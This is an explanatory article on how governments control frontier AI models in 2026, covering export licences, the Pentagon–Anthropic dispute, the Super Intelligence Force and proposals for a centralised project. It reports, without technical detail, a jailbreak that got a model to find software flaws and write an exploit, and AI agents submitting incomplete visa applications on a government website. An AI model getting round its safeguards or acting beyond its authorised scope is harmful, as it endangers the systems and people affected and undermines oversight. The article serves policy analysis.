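# State control of superintelligent AI and the national security risks of proprietary military AI

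## What does it mean for a state to control a superintelligent system?

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) means a government's power to own an AI system, decide who may use it, or direct what it does. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and in 2026 both governments intervened to decide who could have them. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using two American models, and the Chinese government held up the sale of a Chinese-founded AI firm to an American one. Some strategists hold that an AI far more capable than people, which nobody has built yet, would let the only state that had it dominate all the others, and they want governments to plan for that now.

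### Models, weights and access

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can, for example, both write software and answer questions about chemistry. The frontier moves quickly. *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) reports that the three large American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026.

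Developers train a model by using software to adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model gives useful answers. These numbers, called the *model weights*, are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are hard to guard because a copy works as well as the original, and a thief can take one while leaving the original in place.

The owner of a *proprietary model* keeps the weights secret. Customers send requests over the internet to computers controlled by the owner or its cloud provider, where the model runs, and receive only the answers. The makers of an *open-weight model* publish the weights for anyone to download. Every new model in TecAdmin's list for November is proprietary, including Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba.

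The owner of an AI model sets the terms on which others can access it remotely. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public, but offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that have passed its verification programmes. Neither group of customers receives a copy of the model.

| | Remote access | A copy of the weights |
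|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On computers that the owner or its cloud provider controls | On machines of the holder's choosing |
| Who can see the requests | The owner, unless a contract rules it out | The holder |
| Who sets the safeguards | The owner | The holder, who can retrain the model to remove them |
| How use can end | The owner closes the account or retires the model | The owner has no switch to turn off |
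| What the user needs | An account and money for the fees | Specialised chips, electricity and skilled staff |

Governments can also monitor the chips that these systems need. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, urge states to track high-end AI chips as well as protect weights, so that terrorists and other rogue actors get neither. A stolen copy also becomes outdated, because the thief gets the model as it stood on the day of the theft, without the methods and people needed to train the next one.

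### Three kinds of control

Ownership is the plainest kind of control. An owner can copy the weights, change them, sell them or delete them. Companies own the frontier models, and private money paid for most of the work. *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private American investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Owners also have the right not to release a model. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in late September 2026 because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

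Governments can decide who may use a model without owning the company that sells it or holding the model's files. They can set export rules, review company sales, or forbid their own agencies to buy it. Manus, a start-up founded in China and now based in Singapore, sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion in December 2025. China's commerce ministry opened a review under its export-control and technology-transfer rules a month later, and in March 2026 officials told two of the founders not to leave the country during the review, according to Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026).

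Directing a model means choosing its tasks and setting limits on them. A company does this through built-in safeguards and contract terms, while an army does it through orders to the staff who operate the model.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) shows how one kind of control can exist without the others. In early 2026 US forces were using Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran. Anthropic owned the weights and refused to allow Claude to be used for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they would obey the law and should not have to clear wartime decisions with a company. After the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, meaning a supplier that endangers national security and whose products can be barred from defence systems. The designation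 let officials decide whether their own side could use Claude, but it did not give them the weights or the power to lift Anthropic's two limits.

Segal describes a more settled arrangement in China. Technology firms and the state do not always share interests there, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command and steers private companies toward its goals. On his account, the Party directs these companies to a considerable extent without formally owning them.

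### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

Researchers use *superintelligence* for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a broad range of intellectual work. Nobody has built a system that experts agree is superintelligent, and Jowi Morales judged the latest frontier models "nowhere near" that level in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). OpenAI's boldest claim is about AGI. The company welcomed the public to "the AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

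The US administration now uses nearly the same term for a much wider range of systems. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super". On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised clients that the order binds only agencies, changes no statute and, for now, gives the new term the legal meaning of the old one. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so "Super Intelligence" in a federal document may refer to a chatbot or a program that ranks loan applications.

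Trump also gave his science and technology assistant 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact.

Politicians in Washington currently use both senses. The White House web page *Lead the World in SI* promises to maintain American "SI dominance", meaning a lead in AI generally. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning the hypothetical system. Both bills are still in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. In The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, objects that the official term exaggerates what current AI can do, and a computer scientist calls the new name "just marketing". Spelling can help readers tell the two senses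 apart, because researchers usually write the term as one word and the administration as two.

### How capable the models are, and how fast they improve

The best models of late 2026 do well where someone can check the answer and less well where the work calls for judgment. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, when it has tools to work with. The usual measure of pace is the time horizon, which METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines by the time that human experts need for a task: a model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed on half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. On the original chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's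 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the statistics and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Progress may also be speeding up. After eleven weeks of work on Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is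 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR attributed most of that acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar argument against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, Naam argues that real research is messier than test tasks and that models manage much shorter stretches of it than the charts imply. He has little comparable data from Anthropic. According to Segal, many leaders of the frontier companies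 think superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and computing power, but other researchers doubt it.

### Four concerns

The first worry is that a state will withhold models from other countries. The United States and China are *producer states*, which host frontier developers; most others are *dependent states*, which rely on those developers' models. According to Segal, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. A bank in a dependent state that has built its work around a proprietary American model has only remote access to it, so a decision in Washington can cut the bank off. Segal warns that the companies could also cut off a country, for instance in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

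Secret use by armed forces and intelligence agencies troubles people for a different reason, which is that outsiders cannot check it. Independent researchers can download and test an open-weight model, but they cannot examine a proprietary one on a classified network. The strongest model may not be public. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A legislature or a rival government may not know what such a system can do or how an army uses it.

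Another fear is of attacks on power grids, which are part of a country's *critical infrastructure*, the systems whose failure would endanger a society. Hendrycks and colleagues list among possible future weapons an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, and they warn that terrorists could use AI for similar attacks. To cut the power, an attacker has to affect *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers and pumps, and access to an office network may not be enough. An order on AI and cyber defence that Trump signed in June 2026, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), aims in part to protect critical infrastructure.

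Food supplies are vulnerable partly because cold stores and processing plants need electricity from the grid. Attackers might also target the software that runs those plants and schedules deliveries, or use AI to help spread a crop or livestock disease. For both food and power, assessments should establish *uplift*, which is how much an AI system adds to what an attacker or defender could already do with older tools. Restricting access to a strong model may keep it from a utility's own security staff as well as from attackers.

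### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made an early and detailed case for state control in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length work published on 4 June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected a looser joint venture. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work with cloud providers and the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His main reasons were that Chinese spies would otherwise steal the weights, "literally a copy of superintelligence", and that no chief executive should have sole command of what he believed would be the most powerful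 military weapon.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputed the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI was imminent. By April 2026, Alex Perala, editor of Control Plane, thought the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and China's review of Manus bore out the broader prediction that governments would seek control. He did not suggest that either state was already moving aggressively to take over the AI companies. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement with Trump on controls and audits, but it is voluntary and the companies still own their models.

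## How can a government gain control of a model that a private company built?

The agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is the weakest of several ways a government can gain influence over a private model. The stronger ones let officials forbid a sale, commandeer computing power or take over the company. The table lists the American versions from weakest to strongest.

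| Means | How it works | Legal basis in the United States | Use on AI developers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Companies promise controls and audits | None | September 2026 |
| Review before release | Officials test a model before other outsiders get it | Executive order of 2 June 2026; developers opt in | Only with the developer's consent |
| Purchasing contract | The government sets terms as a customer, or stops buying | Procurement law | Routine; the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early 2026 |
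| Export licence | Foreigners need official permission to get the technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | June 2026 |
| Compulsory orders | The government puts its own contracts first and allocates scarce supplies | Defense Production Act of 1950 | To demand reports on large training runs, from 2023 to January 2025 |
| Centralised project | One state-run programme absorbs the computing power | The same act, perhaps with a new statute | None |
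| Nationalisation | The state becomes the owner | An act of Congress, with compensation | None |

### The voluntary measures of 2026

The first of the year's measures, an executive order on AI, nearly failed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then called it off after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

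The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. Under it, a company can ask the NSA whether its model is covered while the model is still in development, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

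Officials therefore see the model before any other outsider if the developer agrees. Under the order, the scheme cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Lennett notes that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

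On 29 September executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, lists these as internal controls that track what the models can do, internal teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. Each company hires its own auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It seems to carry no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders asked for it. By November the administration had not explained how it would check that the firms kept their promises, according to the Associated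 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

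Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force without indicating what authority it would have, El Cronista noted. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's description of the charter, the Force is to review the risks of AI and the existing channels for reporting hacks and breaches, then recommend a stronger federal response "under existing authorities". This suggests that the Force can advise and coordinate, but that any power to compel a company stays with the agencies its members run.

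The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They are therefore due around 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

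The Force is considering compulsory reporting. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". As a reason for considering the requirement, he cited a case uncovered by The New York Times, in which AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. Under such a requirement, officials would learn what had gone wrong with a model but would gain no control over it.

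On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which serves as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. According to the National Law Review, the task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, and prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. Its declared targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, so it adds little to the government's power over developers.

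CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports, from a White House statement, that members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will ensure its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, a softer promise than the others. Both deadlines fall before the Force's recommendations are due, so the companies will set their standards before the government has settled its own role.

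### Who tests the models

Review before release depends on officials who can judge what a model can do. The civilian body responsible is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The office that tests American models for these dangers must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

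The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Other staff have also left. The centre stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. NIST's page shows an assessment of GLM-5.2, though, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

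Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expect that a centre closer to the president would get more attention and perhaps more money. Neither side can yet cite a changed finding or a larger budget.

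The centre's role is also unclear. The NSA runs the classified cyber tests, and the companies are hiring their own auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what is left for government testing to do. Testing methods are immature as well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

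### Contracts and export licences

A government that buys AI can use the contract to set what the model may do and whether the seller must install a copy on government machines. The company can refuse and lose the business. The Pentagon went further with Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the designation rested on two statutes, one on defence supply chains (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and one on the security of federal information technology (41 U.S.C. § 1323). Anthropic challenged the designation on 9 March 2026.

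Grogan argues that governments should avoid this dependence by running open-weight models, which free them from a supplier's usage policy and finances. This is a sound argument for independence, but open-weight models don't give a government exclusive control, because a rival's army can download them too. Grogan also assumes that open-weight models have reached the frontier for most tasks, but the new flagship models released in November 2026, eight months after his preprint, were all proprietary.

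Export law restricts who may receive a technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed software or technology abroad, or shares it with a foreign citizen inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it used export powers to bar foreigners from two American models. Such a licence rule leaves the owner in control of the weights and does not restrict domestic customers.

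### Compulsory powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts that are necessary for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The law dates from the Korean War, when the scarce goods were metals and machine tools, but its wording could also cover AI chips and the data centres that house them.

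So far, presidents have used the Defense Production Act on AI developers only to obtain information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order requiring companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order did not require companies to run any particular test or to report that a model had gained a particular ability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

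### A single state project

Hastings-Woodhouse sketches how a much more ambitious use of the same act could create the kind of government AGI project that Aschenbrenner predicted. The government would place contracts that companies had to accept, then monopolise the supply of computing power for its own project. Private laboratories would have too little left to train successors to their existing models. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the effect would be close to nationalisation. She adds that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts, even though a literal reading of the act seems to allow it.

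Hastings-Woodhouse is concerned that a careless project of this kind could damage national security more than private development does. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. After interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, she drew up seven safety features, most of which concern who can stop the work and on what evidence.

Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which carries the most urgent American intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could dispute a decision before a panel through a representative who kept their names secret. This process is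 based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. To keep it halted, they would have to justify the decision to the internal compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour, and then to increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but expects the need for increasingly senior approval to limit the harm. The president could also order a stop, but only through a designated person on site, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks.

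A civilian board of technical experts, with authority that Congress would write into law, would make the final decision to resume. The teams would need the board's approval before training, after the main phase of training, before using the model inside the project, and each time they gave it access to more systems. Each time, they would have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for the next step. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

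The remaining features are an audit and risk-monitoring team, a division to track rival states and prepare for crises, research on how to verify international agreements, and limits on how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

One advantage of centralisation in this design is that a single project could keep to one set of safety thresholds, while competing companies have a reason to lower theirs when a less careful rival pulls ahead. This solves the race only inside one country, because a president who believed that China was close behind would have the same reason to overrule the board. The board's authority would therefore have to come from Congress, since a president could abolish a board that had been created by executive order.

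### Nationalisation

Nationalisation would give the state all the rights of an owner, but American law makes it hard. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires just compensation for private property taken for public use, which would be very expensive. Grogan gives Anthropic's valuation as $380 billion in February 2026. Google's search and cloud businesses run on models from its AI laboratory, so the government could not easily take the laboratory without damaging the rest of the company.

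A government can take control of a company, or a stake in it, without fully nationalizing it. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. In 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. None of these companies was an AI developer. A government that can already restrict exports, set contract terms and allocate chips may see little to gain from running AI companies itself.

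### China's controls over its own developers

China requires more of its AI developers by law than the United States does, where the government's review of models is voluntary and concerns hacking. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The measures largely concern what chatbots tell the public, and they require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt developers that do not offer their models to the mainland public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it.

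Other Chinese laws give the Communist Party and the security services access to companies. The Company Law requires firms to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate inside them. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The state also buys influence through "golden shares", small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained a seat on its board. These arrangements show that officials can make demands of a developer, but outsiders rarely learn which demands they have made.

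*Military-civil fusion* is the policy of moving technology and skills between civilian companies, universities and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and since 2017 has chaired the commission that directs it. It relies heavily on contracts, joint research and funding, so it can resemble the Pentagon's dealings with American firms. But a Chinese developer is less free to refuse, because publicly rejecting the army's terms, as Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's, would mean defying a strategy that the head of the Party personally leads.

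China also restricts what may leave the country. Exporters need a licence for technologies in an official catalogue. The government added content-recommendation algorithms to it in August 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It applied the same kind of rule to an AI company when it reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus. Officials also told two of Manus's founders to stay in the country, extending control from the technology to the people who built it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in early 2025 that officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers not to travel to the United States. The government cannot use these controls to recall an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 once people abroad have it.

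### The case for and against state control

Supporters of state control argue that decisions on this scale belong with people whom voters can remove. Clayton similarly argues that the public expects the government to hold companies responsible for harm. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites. But the officials who gain control may explain themselves less than the companies did. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge frames AI safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. He wants the decisions "explained and rationalized in the public eye". Hastings-Woodhouse's board and protected channels for dissent would answer part of this objection by letting insiders challenge a bad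 decision, but the public still would not see it.

Security is the stronger argument. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. That supports having the government provide guards, secure buildings and shared intelligence, which it can do while the company keeps its model. It supports a single project less clearly, because one site is easier to defend than several, but a spy who got in could reach everything.

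The danger to the public gives governments another reason to act, since a company suffers only part of the harm if its model helps cause a disaster. A state can order a halt that no company would choose on its own, but it might not do so. Trump withdrew the May draft of his order because he feared it would slow the country down.

Opponents also worry about politicised decisions, and CAISSI's troubles give them some evidence. A president who can dismiss the chief tester within days can also discourage testers from reporting unwelcome results. Those who want the centre closer to the White House reply that an independent centre can do little with $10 million a year. A larger budget and a fixed term for the director could address both complaints, but this would require an act of Congress.

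A government that takes control of a model may lose the researchers who work on it. AI companies pay far more than the civil service, and many of their staff are foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance. Aschenbrenner's joint venture and Hastings-Woodhouse's project would both rely on people from private firms, which would help with pay but not with clearances. Researchers could also resign. The Defense Production Act lets a president redirect chips and contracts, but not force researchers to keep working.

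## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had used export law on AI before, mainly to keep advanced chips from China, but never to restrict access to a model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer, American or foreign, could use either model.

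### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, as did the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with filters meant to stop it from helping with hacking, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing. Selected companies and agencies in that programme had been using an earlier Mythos model since April to repair their own software, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

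Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, he wrote, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the Commerce Department threatened it with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within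 hours it switched both models off for everyone, while its older models kept working.

Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter in which he let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The organisations were all American, and Anthropic described them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could choose who used it.

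He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 either, but it kept discussing with the government which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have access.

### The reported trigger

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

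David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and the company refused. Sacks also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it worked for one kind of request and did not give access to the model's wider hacking abilities. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and warned that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

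*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a Chinese model could already supply everything in Amazon's report that the order kept from China. But the tests were Anthropic's own and covered only the flaws in the report, so they do not show what a skilled attacker could have obtained by developing the technique further.

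Other explanations circulated. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* describes a concern that a China-linked group could access the models and copy their abilities. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* mentions the access that Anthropic had given SK Telecom, a South Korean company. Both summarize other outlets' reporting, so they are weaker evidence than the Amazon report, which Anthropic has confirmed.

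At a House hearing in July, lawmakers asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), what had prompted the order. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, S&P Global (2026) reported, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

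### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests, to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

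The company also promised the government four things. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Much of this resembles the voluntary testing scheme in Trump's order of 2 June. Anthropic had worked with officials on that scheme for weeks, but it made these promises while its best products were under an export ban.

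Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things.

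Lutnick gave a different explanation for lifting the controls. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Other developers could not tell from his post what tests their own models would have to pass.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

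Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, covers *military-intelligence end use*, meaning use by or for the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those services, it can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports. The letter is private, takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

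The second provision applies only if the model is an item that the regulations cover, giving someone access to it counts as an export or a transfer, and there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a listed military intelligence service. Lutnick's order was unprecedented on all three points.

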